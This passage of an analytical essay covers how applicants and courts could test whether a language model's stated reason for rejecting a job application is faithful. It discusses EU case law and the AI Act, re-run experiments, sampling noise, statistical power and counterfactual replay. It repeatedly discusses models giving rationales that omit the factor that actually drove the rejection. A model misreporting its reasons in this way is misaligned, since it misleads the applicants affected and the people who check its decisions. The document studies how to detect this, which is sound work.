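*Danfoss* doesn't require a pattern as overwhelming as the one in *Teamsters*, because the employer's opacity is part of the reason for shifting the burden. In the team lead case, the employer would say that its system is transparent, since every rejected applicant gets a reason. The applicant could answer that a rationale of unknown faithfulness provides no transparency and may be worse than silence, because it discourages further questions. That is a good argument, but the applicant would still need this employer's average rejection rates for men and women, which are much harder for rejected applicants to get than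 for employees or their unions.

In the same judgment, the CJEU accepted that rewarding length of service can disadvantage women, who often start work later or interrupt their careers for family reasons. It still allowed Danfoss to use this criterion without special justification, because experience generally improves performance. An employer that openly penalised career breaks might make a similar argument, but this would be harder if the employer didn't know its model was applying the penalty.

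### An explanation of what the system actually did

European data protection law contains a more direct duty to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

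The explanation she received therefore supported the opposite of the decision she was challenging. An Austrian court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her, and whether she was entitled to enough information to check that what it told her was true. An expert appointed by the court had proposed giving her a long list of information so that she could verify the result, including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers.

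The CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles someone in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A company must explain even a complex procedure, and sending a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. If the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, the company had to explain how it reached the real result. The CJEU suggested that for this kind of profiling the national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

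For a language model, that would mean telling the applicant how editing the file affects the model's decision. An employer could report that the model rejected the original in 80 of 100 runs and a version without the career break in 35 of 100. This describes the model's behaviour, whereas the model's own rationale is only more generated text. An employer that simply forwards the rationale would be taking a risk under the CJEU's standard, though the judgment concerned a credit score and did not address this situation.

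The GDPR also requires an organisation to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including transparency. Supporters of a reversed burden can fairly cite this provision, but it doesn't make an organisation lose whenever it fails to prove that each stated reason is true. A court would have to go further to reach that result.

### Asking for a fresh decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives applicants another option that doesn't require them to prove anything about the rationale. It restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect someone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Where an organisation makes such decisions because a contract requires them or the person has consented, Article 22(3) lets the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

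An applicant using this right could point to the line about six technicians, explain the career break and ask a recruiter to review the application again. They wouldn't have to show that the break influenced the model, so missing logs and retired models would matter much less. For someone who mainly wants an interview, this right may be more useful than proof of unfaithfulness.

The right has limits. A recruiter might review the application and reject it for the original reason, or for a new one. Neither result would show whether the model's rationale was faithful, and the employer may already have filled the vacancy. If a recruiter genuinely made the original decision after reading the model's recommendation, Article 22 may not apply. The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by treating a score as an automated decision if the business receiving it relies on it heavily.

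In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of changes to the EU's data rules, so applicants should check the current text before relying on it.

### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act will add rules on both logs and explanations. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But for hiring systems, Article 12 does not specifically require a record of the prompt, the sampling settings or the seed, so an employer could comply with the logging rules and still be unable to repeat a decision.

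These duties are not yet in force because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to apply. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly.

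Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, so a recruiter's involvement doesn't automatically exclude the applicant, as it may under Article 22 of the GDPR. It has no rule on who must prove that an explanation is accurate.

Whether Article 86 already applies is uncertain. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and its exceptions do not mention the chapter containing Article 86. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte likewise writes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Omnibus postpones particular obligations but does not change the general date. An applicant could therefore argue that the right to an explanation exists now. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December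 2027, and an employer could argue that no hiring system falls under Article 86 before then. Both readings are plausible, so an applicant who needs an explanation today can more safely rely on the GDPR, provided the decision was automated.

### Trade secrets, cost and safer wording

Employers and software companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet argued. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

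The objection is also weaker for re-runs than for disclosure of a formula, because an experimenter can send the model files and read its output without seeing its parameters. A court could let an independent expert run the employer's system and report the results to both sides without publishing the prompt. The same arrangement would protect the other applicants' files.

Cost is a more practical problem, and most of it is labour. Suppose an experimenter runs five versions of the file 200 times each, with 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output per run. At illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, the 1,000 runs would cost $13.50. A person would also have to write the edits, check them and explain the results. If that took four hours per challenge, 500 challenges would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. A large employer could afford that, and might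 get its software supplier to do the work, but a small firm might stop giving reasons instead.

A rule that applies only to stated reasons would not have helped Meister, because Speech Design never gave her one. If employers lose when they can't prove their reasons, some will give none or a vague one, such as that other candidates were a closer match. The burden of proof therefore works only if employers also have a duty to give specific reasons.

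Regulation B imposes such a duty. A lender can't merely say that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The regulation's sample forms also come with a warning, which CustomsMobile reproduces, that ticking the closest available reason is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

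Even so, a cautious organisation could word its reasons so broadly that they would be hard to refute and tell the applicant very little. The CFPB's commentary allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". An employer under a similar rule might write "employment history", which would cover the career break, the lack of management experience and most of the CV.

The pressure to prove a rationale true could also lead to better systems. An employer that expects to defend its reasons might build them from separately scored criteria, as lenders do, or use something like Luo and colleagues' removal wrapper. Neither method guarantees a faithful rationale, but both give the employer more to test and defend than a sentence written by the model.

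### Proving a cause that nobody can observe

An employer with complete records might still be unable to prove its rationale true. The log contains the model's input and output, and neither shows directly what caused the model to write "reject". If the law demands proof that nobody can provide, the employer loses every challenge, whether or not its rationales are faithful. That would be unfair to employers in the same way that supporters of this view say the current burden is unfair to applicants.

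Supporters of this view can point out that courts already require proof of this kind. An American employer that relies on the same-decision defence must prove that it would have made the same decision if it had ignored the protected trait, even though nobody observed that hypothetical decision. Courts settle such questions by inference, and they have more evidence when a model made the decision than when a manager did, because the model can be run again with one fact changed.

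The reply works better for some complaints than for others. An employer can test whether adding management experience or removing the career break reduces rejections, but it cannot test every other detail in the CV. Even Arcuschin and colleagues, who used long lists of candidate factors, could not know that a list was complete. An employer could therefore never finish proving that its rationale omitted nothing important.

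A more workable rule would have the applicant name the factor they suspect, as the applicant for the team lead job can. The employer would then have to provide the records or run the test under supervision, and would lose on that factor if it did neither. Applicants would no longer lose for lacking a prompt they had never seen, and this wouldn't require employers to disprove influences that nobody had suggested.

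That rule still doesn't settle cases where the test is inconclusive. Suppose the model rejects the original file in 74 of 100 runs and the version without the break in 70. These figures are compatible with either a small effect or none. An employer that had to prove the break had no influence would therefore probably lose, and so would an applicant who had to prove that it did.

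## Whether an effect on one file can be told from chance

Suppose the model in the career-break example rejects the unchanged file in 70% of runs and recommends an interview in the rest. An experimenter deletes the break and runs the file once, and the model recommends an interview. There was a 30% chance of getting that result without the edit.

The flip is some evidence that the break affected the decision. If deleting the break lowers the rejection rate to 55%, the edited file gets an interview in 45% of runs, which makes the flip 1.5 times as likely as it would be if the break made no difference. Someone who initially thought an effect of this size and no effect were equally likely should raise the probability of the effect to 60%. If the edited file had been rejected again, they should lower it to 44%. Neither change is large enough to persuade someone who started out sceptical.

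A changed decision after an edit is stronger evidence that the edit had an effect if the model's decision on the unedited file rarely varies. If the model rejected the unedited file in all of 200 runs, we could be 95% confident that it accepts that file in no more than about 1.5% of runs. An acceptance on the first run with the edited file would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

### How much results vary between runs

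Ul Haq and colleagues ran unchanged CVs through GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol seven times. Few verdicts changed, but the shortlists were much less stable. For each of 11 jobs, they averaged every CV's scores over the seven runs and took the top five as the reference shortlist. In a single run, Luna's top five left out an average of 29.6% of those CVs, or about one and a half of the five, and Sol's left out 18.3%, or nearly one.

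A CV's verdict changes only when its own score crosses the cut-off, but it can lose its place on a shortlist because a competitor's score rose by a point. Ties also contributed to shortlist changes, because both models scored in coarse steps. The scores for one CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points for Luna and 1.4 for Sol.

These averages are of little use for judging a borderline file. Suppose a CV's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and the model rejects any score below 50. If the scores average 40, it rejects the CV in more than 99% of runs. If they average 48, it rejects the CV in 69%. An edit that raised the average from 48 to 49.5 would lower the rejection rate to 55%.

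Ul Haq and colleagues also added to each CV a line giving a gender, an ethnicity, a region of origin or a name. Depending on the line, between 24.5% and 50% of Luna's shortlisted CVs dropped out of the top five, as did between 3.7% and 14.8% of Sol's. Without the plain re-runs, someone could easily have read Luna's figures as severe discrimination.

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. After an edit, the researchers re-scored only the edited CV and kept its competitors' scores fixed, while in the plain re-runs every score could change. This may be why Sol's shortlist seemed to change less after edits than in plain re-runs. Neither model showed a significant demographic effect on average scores or ranks, but Ul Haq and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unbiased, noting that unstable results can hide a bias as well as look like one.

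Variation also depends on the decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study that re-ran unchanged prompts through a clinical system. Pairs of runs disagreed 2.2% of the time about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% of the time about caution with controlled drugs. An experimenter therefore has to measure the variation in the employer's own system, preferably on the applicant's own file.

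Some average effects are far larger than the variation between runs. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured how far added influences shifted models' choices in triage dilemmas. The average shift was 15.0 percentage points, while repeating the baseline at temperature 1 moved the results by 1.1. Both figures average over many comparisons, each run eight times, so random errors largely cancel. For a single file with a 70% rejection rate, eight runs give an estimate with a standard error of 16 points.

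### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, can reduce variation between runs but does not always eliminate it. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, decide which of two good answers to a question was better. At temperature 1, with 50 runs of each of 29 questions, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority. At temperature zero, with 10 runs per question, these shares fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

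Most of the instability was in close cases. At temperature 1, each model gave the same verdict every time on about three in ten questions. On 28% of questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan attributes the disagreement that remained at temperature zero to the provider's systems. But the experiment randomised which answer came first, and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the first, so the order may account for some of that disagreement.

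Other studies repeated the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's output differed about a quarter of the time and a small Llama model's differed less than a tenth of the time. These figures count any change of wording as a difference, so verdicts would have changed less often. The small models in Rastogi's experiment never changed their choice. Roy and colleagues ran each CV 20 times at temperature zero to allow for variation between calls.

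The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Language models do billions of such sums, with much smaller rounding errors.

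The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on other people's requests. To save time, the server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software may divide the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be completely fixed for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request lands in. Horace He set out this explanation in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the post that gives unpredictable changes in server load as the main reason identical requests produce different outputs.

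The differences are usually too small to matter. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their order. Every later token then depends on different text, so one reversal near the start of a rationale can lead to a different verdict at the end.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test that sent one prompt to the small open model Qwen3-8B 50 times in batches of different sizes. The model gave three or four distinct outputs, depending on the software component, and up to 18 in a second test that mixed prompts of different lengths. A mode that always does the arithmetic in the same order gave only one distinct output in each test, but took about 34% longer on average.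 This mode can also fix the random draws at temperatures above zero, so an employer that hosts its own model and records the seed could repeat a run exactly.

Reproducing a verdict exactly doesn't rule out luck, since another seed might have led to an interview. A deterministic model can also be very sensitive to small edits. Ul Haq and colleagues tested one called Laya, which returns a verdict without writing text. It gave identical results in all seven runs, but adding one line to a CV removed between 11.8% and 23.5% of the shortlisted candidates. It was also hardly better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

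For this applicant, an experiment at temperature zero could hide the effect. Suppose the model writes its verdict first, as a single word. If "reject" has a probability of 70% with the break and 55% without it, the model will reject both versions nearly every time at temperature zero, and the break will seem to make no difference. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, the break would seem to decide the verdict entirely. The employer ran its system at temperature 1, so the experimenter should too.

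### Results from 200 runs of each version

The figures in this table are invented. The experimenter runs three versions of the applicant's file 200 times each.

| Version of the file | Rejections | Fall in rejection rate | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 140 (70%) | | |
| Career break removed | 110 (55%) | 15 points | 6 to 24 points |
| Experience of managing staff added | 136 (68%) | 2 points | −7 to 11 points |

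If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rejection rates for two versions and *n* is the number of runs of each, the interval is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*}.

The interval for the career break doesn't include zero. If the break had no effect, chance would produce a difference of 15 points or more, in either direction, about once in 500 experiments. If the control edits left the rejection rate near 70%, this is good evidence that the break counted against the applicant. The rationale doesn't mention the break, so it is incomplete. This evidence doesn't establish whether the break changed the outcome of the original run.

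The experimenter should choose the number of runs before starting. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, which requires about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs per version. For rates of 70% and 55%, this gives 160. Smaller effects need far more runs because the difference is squared. To detect a fall from 70% to 66%, similar in size to the hiring effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found, the experimenter would need about 2,130 runs per version. This is why 74 rejections in 100 runs against 70 settles nothing. The true difference could be 16 points, or 8 points the other way.

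If the employer's system gives scores, comparing average scores takes fewer runs than counting verdicts. In the earlier bell-curve example, removing the break raised the average score from 48 to 49.5. Detecting this effect would take about 112 runs per version using scores and about 180 using verdicts.

The model's probabilities would be even more informative if the experimenter could see them. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities detected effects much better than counts of changed answers, which miss a shift from 95% to 85% if the answer stays the same. For a model that gives its verdict first, reading the probability of "reject" once could replace hundreds of runs. But the interface that Ul Haq and colleagues used for the GPT-6 models doesn't provide these probabilities, so an experimenter testing those models has to count verdicts over many runs.

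### Showing that the stated reason made no difference

For management experience, the rejection rate fell by only 2 points and the interval includes zero, so the experiment found no clear effect. But the interval extends to 11 points, and an effect of that size would mean that the stated reason mattered a good deal. The experiment hasn't ruled that out, so the applicant can't yet call the rationale unsound.

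Young and Matthews had the same difficulty with a much larger experiment. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain and varied only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their second study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They could show that any differences in pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were smaller than one point. But their first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the decision to prescribe a strong opioid, which is yes or no like a hiring verdict. They therefore describe these results as no detected difference, not as proof of no difference.

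To show that an effect is negligible, the experimenter first has to decide what counts as negligible. Suppose the limit is δ = 5 points in either direction. In the standard equivalence test, the whole 90% interval for the difference must lie between −5 and 5. If the stated reason really has no effect, the number of runs per version needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²,

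where *p* is the common rejection rate. At 70% this gives about 1,440. A limit of 10 points would need only 360 runs, but a test with that limit could dismiss a 9-point effect as negligible. Statistics can't settle which limit is right, because that depends on how much influence a reason must have before it is fair to cite it.

Running each version 1,440 times, for 2,880 runs in total, would cost about $2 with GPT-6 Luna or $28 with GPT-6.1 Sol at the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report for their own screening prompt. It would cost somewhat more if the model also wrote a rationale. The runs would take between five and nine hours one after another at typical response times. An employer would need just as many runs to prove that the break had no effect.

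An applicant who doesn't need to show pretext can make a more modest claim from the original 600 runs. There were 110 rejections with the break removed and 136 with management experience added, a difference of 13 percentage points with an interval from about 4 to 22. So removing the break helped more than adding the experience listed as missing in the rationale. Citing only the weaker factor would be misleading, even if it had some influence.

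### The cost of trying many factors

So far the applicant has suspected one factor from the start. Someone with no particular suspicion might test 20, such as the applicant's age, postcode and hobbies. If none of them has any effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An applicant who reported only the successful test would have a result that looked convincing but was almost no evidence. Employers can similarly try several ways of removing the break and report the one that changed the model's output least.

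The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for 20 tests. The 15-point result for the career break would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so it would just pass. But the correction makes effects harder to detect, so the experimenter would need about 304 runs per version instead of 160.

A significant result is weaker evidence when it is one of many tests. Once Yang and colleagues compared each edit with a paraphrase in their re-examination of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six significant results.

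Roy and colleagues put different Indian surnames on the same CVs and found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. They then looked through the individual scores and found that one model gave a CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. A real applicant named Pooja Nadar would understandably see discrimination in that. But the study used 80 names for each CV, 14 jobs and four models, so there were thousands of scores in which to find a striking pair, and some of the pairs they found favoured the disadvantaged group.

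The best protection is to fix the test in advance, which researchers call preregistration. Young and Matthews describe a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction. For the team lead job, both sides could agree in writing on the edits, the controls, the number of runs and the result that would count as an effect. They should also say how to combine the results from several versions of an edit. If the applicant tests three ways of removing the break and must find an effect in all of them, the extra versions don't raise the risk of a false alarm. If an effect in one is enough, that risk could reach 14%.

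The number of runs needs to be set in advance because people tend to stop when they like the result. If there is no real effect, someone who plans 200 runs per version, checks after every 20 and stops at the first significant difference will still find one about 19% of the time, not 5%.

If the applicant suspects no particular factor, the experimenter could test 20 on one set of runs, then retest the most promising one on a fresh set. A factor that stood out only by luck would have about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the same direction the second time. The second estimate is also fairer, because the largest of 20 measured effects is usually an overestimate. The retest takes a few hours of computing.

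### What more runs cannot fix

More runs give a more precise rejection rate for one text, but that rate still has to be compared with the rates for paraphrases of the applicant's file. If harmless paraphrases had rejection rates from 50% to 80%, a rate of 55% without the break would be unremarkable, even if a million runs had measured it precisely.

The experimenter therefore needs more versions as well as more runs. Suppose there are 19 paraphrases, each changing about as much text as the edit that removes the break. If the break has no effect, removing it is one more rewording, and that version has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the lowest rejection rate among the 20 versions. Running each version 200 times takes 4,000 runs.

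The wording of the employer's instructions matters too. When Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without meaning to change the task, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. An experimenter who reconstructs the employer's prompt from memory could run it thousands of times and precisely measure a system that behaves differently from the employer's.

A change of model causes the same problem. Suppose the employer's old model rejected the file 70% of the time with the break and 55% without it, while its replacement rejects both versions 40% of the time. Running the replacement more times would not show what the old model did. Young and Matthews found that the same patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another. The configurations also differed in provider, software and prompt format, so the model wasn't the only possible cause, but an employer's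 replacement system may differ in all these ways too.

A provider can also change its system without changing the model's name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned developers that identical requests could give slightly different outputs over time, and supplied a "fingerprint" with each response to help them track such changes. If the system changes during an experiment in which all the unedited copies of the file were run first, the change could look like an effect of the edit. Alternating between edited and unedited copies avoids this.

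Employers that keep records can check whether they still have the right system by re-running a few hundred other files from the same month. If the model varies as much as GPT-6 Luna did in Ul Haq and colleagues' test, two runs of the same CV should disagree at most about 11% of the time. If the new verdicts differed from the recorded ones for 25% of the files, chance would not explain the difference, and the experimenter would have to find out what had changed before re-running the applicant's file.

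## Whether a tendency to reject shows what caused this rejection

Suppose the experimenter ran each version of the applicant's file a million times instead of 200, and still found rejection rates of 70% with the career break and 55% without it. Those rates would be practically exact, so we would know that the break makes the model more likely to reject this file. We still wouldn't know whether the break caused the applicant's rejection, because that rejection came from a single run that is already over.

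*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Re-running the file shows how the break changes the file's chances, which is the effect of a cause. The applicant wants to know why this run ended in rejection, which is the cause of an effect, and an average effect is not enough to establish that. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who took a drug and died. Even the best possible experiment typically gives only a range for the probability that the drug killed her.

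Unlike an experiment on Ann's drug, re-running the file doesn't rely on evidence about other people. The remaining uncertainty comes from the random sampling of tokens.

### A range from 21% to 64%

The bounds on the probability of necessity apply to many runs of one file just as they apply to many applicants. For rates of 70% and 55%, they are

(0.70 − 0.55)/0.70 ≈ 21% and (1 − 0.55)/0.70 ≈ 64%.

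The "more likely than not" threshold falls inside this range, so neither side can prove its case from the rates. Tian and Pearl proved in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000) that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that no statistical method can narrow them without further assumptions. The million runs therefore don't narrow the range.

A larger or smaller effect could settle the matter. If the model rejects the original file 70% of the time, the applicant succeeds when removing the break brings the rate below 35%, because the lower bound on the probability that the break caused the rejection then exceeds one half. The employer succeeds when the rate stays above 65%, because the upper bound then falls below one half. An effect of 4 percentage points, similar to the hiring effects Arcuschin and colleagues found, would leave the rate at 66%, so this applicant would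 lose.

Rates between 35% and 65% leave the question open unless we know more about how the outcome arises. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses such causal knowledge to tighten the bounds. For a language model, the relevant knowledge is how the software turns probabilities into words.

### Three ways to pair the draws

In a system that outputs only one word, "reject" or "interview", the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "reject" if the number is below the model's probability of rejection. For the applicant's file, that probability is 0.70. To say what the same run would have written without the break, we have to decide whether the random number would have been the same.

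If the software had used the same number, the edited file would have received an interview only if that number was between 0.55 and 0.70. That range covers 15 of the 70 percentage points that led to rejection in the original run, or 21%. If the software had drawn a fresh number, the edited file would have had its usual 45% chance of an interview, whatever happened in the original run. If it had used the opposite number (0.9 in place of 0.1, for example), every original number below 0.45 would have led to an interview, which is 45 of the 70 points, or 64%.

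| Result in 1,000 pairs of runs | Same number | Fresh number | Opposite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection with and without the break | 550 | 385 | 250 |
| Rejection only with the break | 150 | 315 | 450 |
| Rejection only without the break | 0 | 165 | 300 |
| Interview with and without the break | 300 | 135 | 0 |
| **Share of rejections that needed the break** | **21%** | **45%** | **64%** |

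Every column has 700 rejections with the break and 550 without it. An experimenter who runs the two versions separately sees only those totals, so no number of runs can show which column is right.

The same-number column assumes monotonicity, meaning that an edit that makes rejection less likely overall never turns an interview into a rejection. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe assumptions like this one as plausible but untestable.

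In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) instead assume that a system's outcomes under different inputs are independent, which gives the fresh-number value of 45%. They consider this appropriate when everything that directly influences the outcome is observable, but not when a hidden factor might affect it under both inputs. An experimenter with the employer's records can observe everything except the draw, so the choice between 21% and 45% depends on whether we count the draw as something that would have stayed the same.

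The opposite-number column is hard to defend as a description of real software and mainly shows how wide a range of probabilities is consistent with the rates. Under both of the more natural pairings, the probability is below one half, so an applicant who had to show that the break was probably why they got no interview would lose.

### Replaying the original noise

Two groups of researchers have worked out how to keep the draw the same while changing a model's input. Both use the Gumbel-max method of choosing tokens. For each possible token *i*, the software draws a separate random number *g*ᵢ, called noise, from a bell-like curve known as the Gumbel distribution. It adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability *p*ᵢ and writes the token with the highest total:

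ln *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ.

This method samples each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. It also separates those probabilities from the randomness used in sampling, so an experimenter can change one and keep the other fixed.

Suppose the noise in the applicant's run was 0.3 for "reject" and 0.8 for "interview". With the break, the totals are −0.06 and −0.40, so the software writes "reject". Without the break, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. The totals become −0.30 and 0.00, so the same noise produces "interview", and the rejection in this run depended on the break. If the noise had been 0.5 for both words, the software would have written "reject" either way. Across all the noise that could have produced the original rejection, removing the break changes the verdict 21% of the time, the same figure as in the same-number column.

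Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this into two small open models. Their software stores the random number generator's state at each token, which takes far less space than storing the noise itself, and regenerates the noise for the replay. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story in which Captain Lyra finds a magic island and ends up alone, then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence. With fresh noise, the story soon diverged. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical and Maeve still found the island, but the new name had altered the probabilities enough that she got her lost love back instead of ending up alone.

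Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They had Llama generate 114 people with jobs and incomes, and the men and women had the same median income. When they changed each person's sex and replayed the noise, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the medians had not revealed this, which supports the applicant's view that averages can hide what happened in individual cases.

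Usually nobody has stored the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, showed how to infer it from the text and the model's probabilities. Their method simulates random noise under the condition that every token in the text had the highest total at its position. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use a variant to produce improved versions of students' essays that stay close to the originals. They describe the recovered noise as a state that would have led the model to write the text, which is weaker than claiming it was the actual state.

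An experimenter could recover a thousand sets of noise from the applicant's one-word rejection and replay each on the edited file. About 214 would produce an interview. This again gives a 21% probability, without establishing whether the edit would have changed the result in this run. Even that probability assumes that the employer's software works like Gumbel-max.

### Samplers that agree on the probabilities and disagree on the cause

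Other software can produce the same probabilities by inverse transform sampling, which puts the tokens in a fixed order and gives each a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability. It then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and writes the token whose segment contains it. If "reject" and "interview" are the only options, this method also gives 21%. With more than two options, the answer can depend on the order of the tokens, as Oberst and Sontag show with an example of four outcomes.

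Suppose the model can also write "refer", which sends the file to a recruiter. With the break, the probabilities are 70% for "reject", 10% for "interview" and 20% for "refer". Without it, they are 55%, 45% and zero. The rejection rates are the same as before, but the share of rejections that would have become interviews is different.

| Method of choosing the word | Share that become interviews |
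|---|---|
| Inverse transform, in the order reject, interview, refer | 21% |
| Gumbel-max | 32% |
| Inverse transform, in the order interview, reject, refer | 50% |

In the last row, numbers from 0.10 to 0.80 lead to "reject" with the break, but only those above 0.45 do without it. Removing the break therefore changes the rejection to an interview for numbers from 0.10 to 0.45, which is 35 of the 70 percentage points.

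Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it satisfies counterfactual stability, the condition that an edit should not change the observed outcome to another unless it makes that other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. But all three rows satisfy this condition for these probabilities. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022), Haugh and Singal object that many other mechanisms also satisfy it, and recommend calculating the range of values that the condition allows, which here is 21% to 50%. With only two verdicts, stability gives the lowest value compatible with the rates, so this seemingly neutral assumption favours the employer.

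Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a theory of human choice from the 1920s, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise. If there are more than two options and the noise for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. They acknowledge that this defense is mainly an appeal to precedent.

When a known system has already made a decision, nobody needs to appeal to precedent, because an engineer can read the code to find out which method the system uses. Ann's doctors have nothing like this code to read. But the result may be hard to accept as an explanation of the rejection. Two companies could run the same model on the same file with the same probabilities, and the break would have made the applicant lose the interview at one company but not at the other because their software lists words in a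 different order.

### When the rationale comes first

The one-word result also requires the model to write its verdict first. If it writes a rationale first, the noise affects dozens of tokens before the verdict, and the verdict depends on those tokens.

Suppose the model opens half its rationales with management experience and half with technical skills, whether or not the file includes the break. When it opens with management, it rejects the file 90% of the time with the break and 50% without. When it opens with technical skills, the break helps slightly, and it rejects the file 50% of the time with the break and 60% without. The overall rates are still 70% and 55%. If the noise stays the same at both steps, removing the break prevents 20 of every 70 rejections, or 29%. The overall rate falls by only 15 points because removing the break also causes some new rejections.

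The applicant can do better than 29%, because the model's rationale for rejecting them begins with management experience. Among runs that begin that way, the bounds are 44% and 56%. This range still includes 50%, but it is much narrower than 21% to 64%. The rationale can therefore be useful evidence about the run even if it is unfaithful. This assumes that the model would have opened the same way without the break, which an experimenter could not take for granted.

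In a real rationale, the edited file soon leads to different words, and "the same draw" then means little more than the same list of random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly. If the new rationale has one extra word near the start, the noise that originally helped to choose "reject" may now help to choose a comma. If the new rationale is longer than the original, the verdict depends on noise that the original run never used.

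*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism. Replaying noise from an observed text favours the tokens in that text, even if they mean something different in the new context. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. When the bear is replaced with a lion, option 2 is to face it. Replay makes option 2 more likely, although the original choice suggests caution. A hiring prompt that numbers the verdicts and shuffles them for each file would have the same problem.

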